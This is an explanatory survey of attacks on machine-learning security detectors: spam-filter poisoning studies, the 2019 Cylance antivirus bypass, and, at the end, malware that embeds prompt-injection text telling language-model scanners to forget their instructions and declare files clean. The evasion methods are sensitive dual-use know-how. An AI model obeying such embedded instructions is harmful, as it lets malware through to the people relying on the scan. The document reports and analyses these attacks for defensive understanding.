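Five months after that review, Guillion and Graham-Cumming described a poisoning attack that needed only three messages. It followed from their single-word attack on POPFile, in which 1,000 copies of a word slightly associated with legitimate mail, such as "one", outweighed everything else in a spam message. Users who find such a message in their inbox will normally mark it as spam, as POPFile encourages them to do.

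That correction corrupts the filter's word counts, because POPFile counts every copy of a word when it trains as well as when it scores a message. Correcting one message that contains 1,000 copies of a word adds 1,000 to the word's spam count. Suppose "thanks" has occurred 50 times in 100,000 words of spam and 300 times in 100,000 words of ham, making it six times as common in ham. After one such correction, it is more than three times as common in spam.

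Guillion and Graham-Cumming tested the attack on a short, friendly email in which the sender thanked the recipient, promised to look at something next week and wished him a nice week-end. POPFile had classified it as ham with near certainty. They sent three spam messages, each with 1,000 copies of "thanks", "next" and "end". POPFile let all three through, and the researchers reclassified them as spam. When they ran the friendly email through POPFile again, it was classified as spam.

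They had chosen the three words to match that email. They argued that a spammer who sent the same person hundreds of messages padded with random common words would happen to include such words anyway, but they did not test this. They also thought that with 10,000 copies of a word, telling POPFile that the blocked email was legitimate might not be enough to restore it. Adding that many copies would make each spam message more than 58 kB longer, which was a real burden for spammers in 2006.

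The attack has simple remedies. POPFile already had a list of very common words that it ignored, and Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested making it longer. Other options were to cap how many times a word counts in one message or to ignore nearly neutral words. SpamBayes counts each word only once per message, so an attacker who wants to poison it quickly has to put many different words in each message.

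### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on SpamBayes, which they chose because it relied on machine learning alone and had over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin used the same basic algorithm as SpamBayes.

SpamBayes first adjusts each word's raw score for how often it has seen the word:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

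*N(w)* is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is a default score for unknown words, and *s* sets the weight of that default. The adjustment prevents one chance occurrence from giving a word an extreme score. It protects little against poisoning, because the attacker supplies many occurrences of the word. With *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the score of "invoice" would still rise from about 0.13 to 0.90.

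To score a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent significance tests:

$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}, \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \log f(w)\Big)$$

where *n* is the number of words and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. *H* is close to 1 when the words mostly have high spam scores. *S* is the same calculation with 1 − *f(w)* in place of *f(w)*, so it is close to 1 when the scores are mostly low. A message counts as ham if *I* is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

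If a legitimate message has ten words that count toward its score, each with the original "invoice" score of 0.09, its total score *I* is almost exactly 0. If an attacker has raised five of those words to 0.90, *I* is about 0.48 and SpamBayes labels the message "unsure". With eight words raised, *I* is about 0.96 and SpamBayes treats the message as spam.

Nelson and colleagues reasoned that adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and that raising a word's score never lowers a message's total score. Adding more words can therefore only help the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would do best to include every possible word. Because that is impractical, their dictionary attack approximates it by including a whole dictionary.

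They tried two word lists, an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings. About 61,000 words were in both. The ordinary mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built around the emails of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, plus the attack emails, which were all labelled as spam.

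With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues concluded that at this level most users would gain nothing from the filter. They counted legitimate mail marked "unsure" as nearly as harmful as legitimate mail marked as spam, since a user must search another folder for it or sort it by hand. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

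The attack emails were 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary training mail. At 1% it would have contained about three times as many. Assuming five letters and a space per word, each attack email would be over 500 kB long. Mason, who had worked with Stern on the 2004 experiment, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the research in *interesting paper* (2008). He wondered how large the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from any one of them.

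### The focused attack

Nelson and colleagues also tested an attacker who wants to block a particular email. In their example, a company competing for a contract wants to keep rival bids from reaching the customer. It sends the customer spam containing the names of its competitors, their products and their employees. If bids follow a standard template, it can add the template's wording. The attack emails can be much shorter than a dictionary, and most of the customer's other mail still arrives.

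Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. They assumed that the attacker could guess each word of a target with a certain probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified 32% of the targets.

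The number of attack emails is uncertain. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. The percentages based on only 20 targets are also rough.

Partial guesses work because poisoning makes the guessed words much spammier and the others only slightly less spammy. Nelson and colleagues saw this difference when they plotted the scores of all the words in three of the targets before and after the attack.

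### Two defences and their costs

The first defence that Nelson and colleagues tested, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), checks each message before the filter learns from it. They drew a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50 from the existing mail, trained the filter with and without the new message, and compared its errors on the test set. They did this five times with different samples and averaged the results. They rejected the message if adding it made the filter much worse.

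RONI caught every dictionary attack email in the test and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between these values separated the two groups completely.

Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. The method also needs five small training runs for every message it checks. An attacker who knew about the check could try to spread the dictionary over many shorter emails, so that each did too little harm to be detected.

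RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. It measures how much a training email worsens the filter's classification of mail the owner already has, but a focused attack targets an email that has not yet arrived.

The second defence leaves the poisoned mail in the training data and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both score too high. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail and used it to score the other half. For each possible threshold *t* they calculated

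$$g(t) = \frac{\text{spam scoring below } t}{\text{spam scoring below } t + \text{ham scoring above } t}$$

They set the lower threshold where *g* was 0.05 and the upper threshold where *g* was 0.95. A second version used *g* values of 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, SpamBayes never classified ham as spam at any attack strength, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails were only 1% of the training mail. Nelson and colleagues concede that the defence failed to separate ham from spam adequately. A user would get the legitimate mail back but would have to sort through most of the spam by hand.

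### How poisoning can let spam through

In all these attacks, the poisoned messages are correctly labeled as spam. Training on them can raise the spam scores of the words they contain but not lower them, so the main result is that the filter blocks legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues found that their attacks had only a marginal effect on the classification of spam.

A spammer could still benefit indirectly. Someone whose filter blocks real mail may switch it off or start searching the spam folder, and will see more advertisements either way.

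Mail labelled as spam can also directly help other spam get through by diluting the evidence against it. If "refinance" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages, its frequency in spam is 20%. After the filter learns from another 9,000 spam messages that don't contain the word, its frequency falls to 2%, and the evidence it provides of spam is only a tenth as strong. If a message contains three such words, their combined evidence shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

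Graham-Cumming tried this in 2006. He trained a naive Bayes filter on a public email collection and ran it on 10,075 of his own messages, 3,417 of them spam. The filter learned from each message as it went, using its own classification as the label. He then repeated the run with extra spam mixed in. Each extra message had the header of a real spam message, so that the filter would classify it as spam, and a body of one random eight-letter string.

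With 100 of these messages for every real spam message, the filter caught under 97% of real spam, down from 99.80%. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and noted that a filter could defeat it by deleting rarely seen words from its database.

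Spammers can do far more if they get their mail into the training data labeled as ham, because the filter then learns to treat words typical of spam as signs of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues excluded this case from their 2008 experiments, though they expected it to make attacks more powerful. The follow-up, *Misleading Learners* (2009), adds a third attack on SpamBayes that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

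An attacker with access to the training data can also delete or duplicate messages in it. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) tests this on a text-message filter that learned from 979 examples and used 48 common words as features. The attack tried to make the filter treat a chosen word, such as "your" or "send", as a sign of ham. The best approach was mostly to delete spam messages containing the word and duplicate ham messages containing it. Someone who can only send messages cannot delete training data, so this attack would normally need an infrastructure failure or an insider.

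### What mail providers have reported

Webmail made it much easier to supply false ham labels. Large providers use "not spam" reports from users to improve a filter that everyone shares. A spammer can open accounts, send spam to them and report it as legitimate.

In a June 2010 lawsuit, Microsoft accused Boris Mizhen and others of manipulating the mail used to train its spam filters. Scarrow (2010), Microsoft's general manager of safety services, set out the allegations in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*. The defendants had allegedly opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. According to the complaint, as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes.

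According to the complaint, the false reports also misled Microsoft's staff. An associate of Mizhen's told Microsoft that the messages could not be spam, since the statistics showed users moving them into their inboxes. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages, so at least part of the alleged success came from staff trusting the poisoned figures. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Virus Bulletin (2010) took the case as a warning to developers of any filter that learns from its users' reports.

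*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) provides broader evidence from four months of users' votes at a large webmail provider. It found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, a practice it called "vote gaming". The votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the computers that sent it could keep sending for longer. Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts by their voting behaviour and identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The count is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but it doesn't measure how much extra spam reached people.

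Google has reported similar attempts against Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) states that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. At least four large-scale attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say whether any succeeded.

Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also advised running each newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail to see how much had changed. The new filter should be released only if it correctly classified a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. This check resembles RONI, except that it tests the whole retrained filter rather than each training message separately. Like RONI, it would miss a focused attack unless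 the fixed set happened to include mail like the target.

This literature contains no comparable reports of attacks that use spam-labelled mail. Mason wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his experiment with Stern and Shepherd. This is fairly good evidence that the dictionary attack was not in use, because an organisation would notice hundreds of huge emails and the sudden loss of a third of its legitimate mail. A focused attack would be much harder to notice. The customer in Nelson and colleagues' example would never see the rival company's bid and might assume that the company had not sent one.

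## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019

In July 2019, two researchers in Sydney got most of the malware they tested past Cylance's antivirus product by adding text from a video game to the malware files. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the method. This evasion attack was much like the good-word attack on spam filters, except that the detector was a neural network and the inputs were working programs.

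### An antivirus product built around a model

Traditional antivirus software recognises malware by signatures, which are pieces of code or data found only in a particular malicious program, and by hand-written rules about suspicious behaviour. The vendor has to analyse each new threat and send customers an update. Cylance, a Californian company that BlackBerry had recently bought for $1.4 billion, sold a machine-learning detector called CylancePROTECT as a better alternative.

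Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports Cylance's claims that it trained the detector on about a billion malicious and harmless files and that the detector could recognise malware two years before anyone wrote it. In a test that Cylance commissioned from SE Labs, a 2015 version detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the company retrained its models about every six months, but that customers had to update only if they wanted the latest improvements.

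Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, Skylight's chief executive and chief technology officer, wanted to know whether a product that relied heavily on machine learning could withstand a determined attacker. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they chose Cylance because it was respected and easy to download. They had also tried to get a product from its competitor CrowdStrike, but it was harder to obtain. The analysis, attack and write-up took about a week.

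### From a file to a score

Skylight Cyber first turned on detailed logging in its own copy of the product. The log showed a score for every file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. The first test file was Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, with a single byte changed. This change hid Mimikatz from many other antivirus products, but Cylance's detector scored it −852 and identified it as malicious.

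The researchers then looked for a way to score files without running the whole antivirus program. CylancePROTECT works on the customer's own computer, so Cylance had to ship the model with the program. The model file was encrypted, and the key was in the program's code, but Skylight didn't need the key at this stage. It wrote a small program that loaded the model through Cylance's own software and requested a score. The altered Mimikatz scored −0.852764, which matched the log.

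Skylight could now score any file as often as it liked and follow the calculation step by step. This is close to white-box access, since the researchers lacked only the files Cylance had used to train the model. Outsiders can rarely get such access to a detector that runs on someone else's server, but anyone who installs a product like Cylance's has a copy of the model to study. A less detailed log and a better-hidden key would have slowed Skylight down but would not have changed how the model weighted a file's features.

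The calculation starts with a parser, which takes a Windows program file apart and measures its properties. Some are simple, such as the number of sections in the file. Others are more complicated, such as the number of functions the program imports from Windows that are useful for injecting code into other programs. Thousands of lines of code then compare these properties with known values. For example, the engine compares the file's date stamp with 3,523 date ranges. Each match raises or lowers one or more entries in a list of 7,000 numbers, which are the features.

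Permeh gave Vice a much larger figure, 4 million features. Skylight suspected that Cylance had started with a very long list of features and kept only the 7,000 most informative, which might explain the difference. This was a guess, like most of what Skylight wrote about how Cylance trained the model.

The engine adjusts the 7,000 numbers to a standard scale and passes them through three matrices, which are tables of learned weights:

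$$\text{score} = f_3\big(C\,f_2(B\,f_1(A\,x))\big)$$

Here *x* is the list of features. Matrix *A* turns it into 256 numbers, *B* turns those into another 256, and *C* turns these into one. The functions *f* squash each result into a fixed range. This is an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, and its matrices contain nearly 1.9 million weights. Skylight, whose researchers disclaimed any expertise in machine learning, mistook the three matrices for an approximation of a neural network.

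An attacker who sees a naive Bayes filter's weights can pick the words that most lower a message's spam score. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others because of the squashing functions between the matrices. Skylight therefore had the entire model but no list of features that made a file look harmless. The researchers considered working through the features one by one but found the prospect overwhelming.

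### Text from a game

The researchers found a shortcut in the code that handled text. Program files contain many strings, or runs of readable characters, such as error messages and the names of functions. Cylance's parser collected every string in a file, calculated a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) for each, and looked up each hash in a large table. Every match changed some of the 7,000 features, so many of them depended on which strings were in the file.

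Strings are far easier to manipulate than most other properties of a program, because anyone can add text to a file. To reduce the number of sections in a piece of malware, by contrast, an attacker has to rework that particular program without breaking it.

Skylight Cyber decrypted the table, but its hashes did not reveal the original text, so the researchers needed strings that were likely to be in the table and to count as harmless. They got a hint from another part of the model file, which listed a few dozen named exceptions for particular families of programs. One exception had the name of a popular online game, which Skylight later identified as Rocket League.

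The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from its main program and added them to the end of the altered Mimikatz, whose score rose from −852 to 999. They then kept only the strings whose hashes were in Cylance's table. According to Skylight, these 60 kilobytes worked just as well.

The added text didn't change what Mimikatz did. A Windows program file begins with headers that list the parts to load into memory and where to start running them. Windows doesn't load text after the last of those parts as code, so Mimikatz still steals passwords. Cylance's parser did count that text. It also still found everything suspicious about the file, since Skylight had removed nothing, but the harmless evidence outweighed the suspicious evidence, as in a padded spam message.

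Skylight mentions two squashing functions, and one of them, the hyperbolic tangent, would produce scores between −1 and 1. If that was the last function in the network, the strings raised its input for Mimikatz from about −1.27 to about 4.92. That increase is nearly five times the 1.27 needed to bring the score to zero.

### The exception list and the learned bias

Some accounts suggest that the malware got through because Cylance had exempted the game from scanning. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* states as fact that the model's bias resulted from programmers whitelisting the game's files. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, wrote that Cylance had evidently trained the product to ignore the game. Skylight's own account distinguishes the exception list from the main model, and most of the evidence suggests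 that the main model failed.

Cylance called its exceptions centroids. A Cylance patent by Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, explains the idea. Each file is a point in a space with one dimension for every measured attribute, and the main classifier draws a boundary through that space between malicious and harmless files. Some files end up on the wrong side. The software looks for clusters of these and draws a region around each cluster, with a centre *c* and a radius *r*. A file *x* falls inside the region if

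$$\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2} \le r$$

Files inside such a region get the opposite of the verdict that the boundary would give them. The method can correctly classify both legitimate programs that look malicious and malware that looks legitimate. According to BlackBerry's *Cylance Engine Integration Guide* (2024), centroids adjust the classification of a group of files between engine updates.

Skylight Cyber found that the engine checked the centroids after calculating the main score, and that the centroids could override that score. The company first considered disguising malware as one of the exempted programs, but dropped the idea because the malware would have to resemble the program in thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change.

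Suppose a malicious file differs from the centre of the game's region by 2 on each of 900 features, which puts it at a distance of 60. If the added strings make 500 of the features match perfectly, the file is still at a distance of 40, far outside the region's radius of 10. In the main model, those 500 features only have to push the total past the threshold and don't have to match anything.

The reported scores also fit this explanation. After the same treatment, Mimikatz scored 999, but WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose only from −1,000 to 545. An exception that simply overruled the model would probably have produced more uniform scores. Skylight later added that text from many other games, including Fortnite, worked just as well as text from Rocket League. The model had apparently learned to treat text from games in general as a sign of a harmless program,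 although some of those games may have had exceptions of their own.

A list of approved files cannot explain the result either. BlackBerry's guide describes a list that contains the hashes of whole files and automatically gives each file a score of 1.0. Malware with some of the game's text attached has a different hash from the game, so it would not be on the list.

Skylight did not report scoring any files with the centroids switched off, which would have been the most direct test. But Cylance also explained the failure in terms of the model's features and did not mention the exceptions.

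It is less clear how the model acquired its bias. Skylight suggested that perhaps Cylance had first made an exception for the game and later retrained the model to classify it correctly. The retrained model might then have relied too much on the game's strings. This guess is supported by the fact that it led the researchers to text that worked. However, text from the other games also worked, which fits the simpler explanation that the training files included many legitimate games whose strings hardly ever occurred in malware.

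Permeh's comments to Vice fit both explanations. He said that the model learns the attributes of good files and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". Ashkenazy told Vice that Cylance had been getting false positives for games, which was more definite than what Skylight had written.

### How often the bypass worked

After trying the strings on Mimikatz and a few other hacking tools, Skylight Cyber tried them on the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit. Skylight reported success with all ten, then downloaded 384 more malicious files from online collections.

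Cylance ran its own tests and reported a much lower success rate for the bypass to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives both sides' figures.

| Who ran the test | Files | How they added the strings | Bypass success rate |
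|---|---|---|---|
| Skylight | Top ten of May 2019 | Once | 100% |
| Skylight | 384 from online collections | Once | About 84% |
| Skylight | The same 384 | Several times | 88.54% |
| Cylance | Not described | Not described | 50% |

The 84% figure comes from Vice. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus* gives "over 83%", and a count of 321 or 322 files would fit both. The higher figure, 88.54%, corresponds to 340 files, so Skylight got another 18 or 19 past the detector by adding the strings repeatedly. The "close to 90%" in the summary of Skylight's article also refers to this higher figure. The CERT/CC note's "approximately 85%" is probably one of these results, rounded.

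Cylance's 50% is harder to explain. CERT/CC calls it a "bypass creation success rate" from internal testing and gives no further details. Cylance may have used different malware, added the strings only once, or defined success more strictly. BlackBerry's guide recommends treating files that score below −0.6 as malware, those between −0.6 and 0 as suspicious and those above 0 as safe. A file whose score rises from −0.9 to −0.3 would therefore move from malware to suspicious, and testers could reasonably disagree about whether to count that as a bypass.

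That ambiguity probably did not inflate Skylight Cyber's figures much. The company wrote that 88.54% of the files were "marked as benign". The average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 after one addition, according to Vice, and to 0.75 after several, according to Skylight Cyber. Many of the files therefore moved well past zero. But 384 files from online collections are not a random sample of the malware that customers encounter, so the true rate for any particular customer could be higher or lower.

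CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort in either case. An attacker who has installed the product can also test each altered file privately and send out only those that pass, so a 50% success rate would just mean discarding half of the files.

Skylight also checked whether another part of the product would catch the malware once it was running. It launched altered files on virtual machines with Cylance's software installed, and the software did not stop them.

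### Cylance's reply

The company first told SecurityWeek that it was aware of an "unvalidated potential bypass" and was investigating whether the researchers had misconfigured the product. By the end of the day, according to SC Media, it had confirmed the problem and promised a fix.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) issued a fuller statement on 21 July, three days after Skylight's publication. The company denied that Skylight had found a "universal bypass" and described a technique that could get malware past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". It also listed other protections in CylancePROTECT, including defences against attacks on a computer's memory and controls on scripts and external devices, and mentioned two other products for detecting and responding to intrusions.

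The objection is correct if "universal" means that the trick works on every file, because the detector still caught 44 of Skylight Cyber's 384 files. But Skylight had used the word to mean a simple method that it could apply to "almost any" malicious program, and its results support that claim. BlackBerry Cylance did not say under what circumstances the technique failed.

The point about other protections is stronger in principle, since a file that passes the scanner can still be caught when it does something harmful. Skylight's tests on virtual machines suggest that this did not happen reliably, but the evidence is limited because Skylight did not say how many files it ran or which optional protections it had switched on. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the machine-learning model took precedence over them.

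BlackBerry Cylance explained that a parser extracts features from a file and an algorithm then analyses them. It said an attacker could manipulate "a specific type of feature" and, in limited cases, cause the model to reach a wrong conclusion. The company did not name the type of feature, but the description matches what Skylight had found about strings.

The fix had three parts:

- The company added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
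- It changed the model so that it could detect when certain features carried too much weight in proportion to the rest.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance had already applied the fix to scoring on its own servers and said the software on customers' computers would receive it over the next few days. As described, these changes make the attack harder but do not rule it out. A monotonic classifier, by contrast, is built so that adding content to a file can never make it look safer.

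Skylight and Cylance had disagreed beforehand about how long a repair would take. Permeh expected the retraining to be quick. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block a list of known strings, but that attackers would easily get around this. He thought that to remove the bias itself, the company would have to reselect its features, depend much less on strings, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. He also argued to Vice that the bias had a purpose, and that if it kept the detector from blocking games, removing it without causing new false positives could not be simple.

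Cylance's fix did more than block a list of strings, and it was ready for the company's servers within three days, which supports Permeh's view on speed. It provides little evidence about Ashkenazy's other concern, because the announcement included no detection rate or false positive rate for the changed model.

BlackBerry Cylance also described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining, and said it was on its sixth generation. This seems at odds with the selling point that Ashkenazy had criticised, that a customer could use one model for years without an update. The exceptions remained after the repair, and BlackBerry's 2024 guide still describes these centroids as part of the engine. If the numbers in the model names are dates, the model for Windows programs was then less than a year old, and the one for Linux programs dated from July 2018.

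### How well the fix held

CERT/CC published its note on 1 August 2019. The next day, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed users to it. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar attacks harder. But it did not expect an easy solution, because it regarded the flaw as an example of a general weakness in machine learning. It wrote that the features Cylance had kept would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room for tampering.

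This argument relied on an analogy with face recognition and the vision systems of self-driving cars, where researchers had already deceived neural networks with a similar structure. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the strict format of program files makes such deception harder. It advised organisations to add other layers of detection, for example on their email servers, and told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside their models.

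CERT/CC also thought that Skylight's way of finding features to manipulate would probably work on other machine-learning products. Skylight was confident of this too, but had tested only Cylance. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Symantec's and Trend Micro's products did not rely on machine learning enough to be at risk. He suspected that Deep Instinct's and Endgame's products were vulnerable to the same kind of analysis, though probably not to exactly the same method.

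In September 2019, Cylance announced the results of a test it had asked an outside lab, SE Labs, to run on the latest version of CylancePROTECT (BlackBerry Cylance, *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*, 2019). SE Labs altered common and damaging malware with Skylight's technique and several others. The product's machine-learning component detected every altered file.

Cylance had requested this test and did not state in its announcement how many files SE Labs used or what the additional techniques were. The result is fairly good evidence that Skylight's trick no longer worked on the enterprise product. It is much weaker evidence against CERT/CC's prediction, which was about attacks that nobody had yet developed.

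Skylight Cyber presented its research at the BSides conference in Sydney on 7 September, almost seven weeks after Cylance announced the fix. Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told the researchers that the enterprise edition was fixed, but they could not verify this and asked readers who had access to that edition to try the bypass on it.

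Skylight's finding is consistent with the SE Labs result, because SE Labs tested only CylancePROTECT. But the finding is hard to reconcile with Cylance's statement to CERT/CC at the end of July that the vulnerability "was fully remediated" and that customers had received the patch automatically. Cylance's posts on the bypass in July and September discuss only CylancePROTECT, so home users could not have learned from them whether they were protected.

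### The dispute over disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Ashkenazy contacted Vice before he contacted Cylance. Zini told SecurityWeek that Skylight considered its discovery a bypass, "for which disclosure is less common", and not a software vulnerability. He added that Skylight did not intend to publish the information needed to carry out the attack and had since given Cylance what it needed for a fix.

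Loeb called this "completely irresponsible" and thought it had cost Skylight its credibility. BlackBerry Cylance ended its statement of 21 July by encouraging researchers to contact it directly. The company had been in a similar argument before. Its *Responsible Disclosure Working for the Greater Good* (2017) responded to a series of articles by another firm, Black Hills Information Security, about bypassing its product. Cylance objected that the articles only showed certain remote-access tools running and connecting to a network, and did not use the tools' more dangerous capabilities.

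Zini's distinction has some basis. The model ran as its programmers had intended, so there was no single faulty line of code, and Skylight expected a proper repair to require retraining. But a customer whose antivirus passes a malicious file is equally exposed whether the cause is a programming error or a learned weight. Cylance called the problem a vulnerability and started to repair it within days, and CERT/CC also treated it as a vulnerability. A few days' private notice would have let Cylance fix at least its servers before anyone else knew about the problem.

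In July, Skylight withheld the name of the game and the list of strings. This gave customers some protection, but perhaps not much. Readers could learn from the article that the name was in the model file, and Skylight had needed only a week to find the bypass without that hint.

The publication in September is harder to defend. Skylight released the name and the strings in the same update that reported the home edition as still vulnerable, although Zini had said in July that the company did not intend to make such information public. Neither CERT/CC nor Cylance reported any attack that used the method against customers, but CERT/CC had published its note before Skylight released the strings.

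### What became of the product

BlackBerry sold Cylance about six years after buying it. SiliconANGLE's *Arctic Wolf acquires BlackBerry’s Cylance endpoint security unit for $160M+* (December 2024) reported that the buyer, the American security company Arctic Wolf, would pay $160 million in cash and 5.5 million of its own shares. Arctic Wolf is privately held and did not disclose the shares' value, so the often-quoted comparison of $160 million with the $1.4 billion BlackBerry paid overstates the loss. Coverage of the sale, such as SC Media's *Cylance offloaded to Arctic Wolf for $160M*, does not connect the lower price with the bypass.

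The sale closed in February 2025, as SecurityBrief's *Arctic Wolf finalises acquisition of BlackBerry’s Cylance* (2025) reported, and Arctic Wolf made the technology part of its Aurora security platform. The company launched Aurora Endpoint Security at the same time, and BlackBerry remained a customer, reseller and shareholder, according to Security MEA's *Arctic Wolf Completes Acquisition of Cylance Assets*.

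The home edition seems to have been discontinued. BlackBerry states in *Cylance Smart Antivirus Support* that it no longer accepts new orders through its online shop and helps only existing customers. SafetyDetectives, a website that reviews and recommends competing products, describes the edition as discontinued in *Cylance Smart Antivirus Review* and advises remaining users to switch.

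## Malware written to sway language-model scanners

Cylance's detector only looked up the fingerprints of strings, so the meaning of the game text that fooled it didn't matter. Some newer scanners use large language models, which respond to the meaning of text. Since 2025, researchers have been finding malware containing sentences addressed to these models. The evidence that attackers are trying this is much stronger than the evidence that it has got malware past a scanner in use.

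### One stream of text

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and performs tasks described in ordinary words. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* how a typical scanner uses one. The scanner sends the model a standing instruction, such as to act as a malware analyst and decide whether a file is dangerous, followed by the file. If the file is a compiled program, other software first extracts its readable strings or reconstructs something like its source code. The model writes a verdict, and the scanner blocks the file or lets it through.

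Language models are good at explaining what deliberately tangled code does, which fixed rules often miss. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Compared with traditional tools that inspect code without running it, the language models did 16% better on precision, the share of flagged packages that are really malicious, and 9% better on the F1 score, which also accounts for missed packages.

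The model receives the instruction and the file as a single run of text. As Cohen points out, it has no dependable way to tell where one stops and the other starts. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by adding text to the material a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose a file contains a password stealer and a sentence saying that the review is over and the file has passed. A human analyst would find that sentence suspicious, but a model that treats it as an instruction will report the file as clean.

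### The Check Point sample

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author named Skynet.

The program's code built a string in memory that was addressed to the model, and a model reading the reconstructed code would come across it. The malware's author used the string to tell the model to forget all previous instructions, act as a calculator on the code that followed, and reply with a fixed phrase reporting that it had found no malware.

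The rest of the program looked unfinished. It first looked for hardware names, network addresses and processes that would suggest it was running in a virtual machine, a check malware often makes to avoid analysts. It then tried to read the user's private key for logging in to other computers, but only printed what it found to the screen, without sending it anywhere. Finally, it unpacked a copy of the anonymity software Tor and set up a connection that an attacker could have used later. Check Point Research thought the program might be an isolated component or a proof of concept.

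The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3, which was connected to a tool for taking programs apart. The model continued its analysis and did not produce the phrase. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a similar result. Check Point describes only one test of each model and thought the malware's text was poorly worded, so the failure doesn't show that better text would fail too. The sample is good evidence that somebody wanted to mislead an AI analyst, though the motive could have been curiosity as easily as crime.

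### Text that vouches for the code

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces text written to sway language-model scanners through 84 malware samples from four families, which Cisco's security research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file and that it only does harmless arithmetic. The computer ignores this comment when it runs the script, which contains no such arithmetic.

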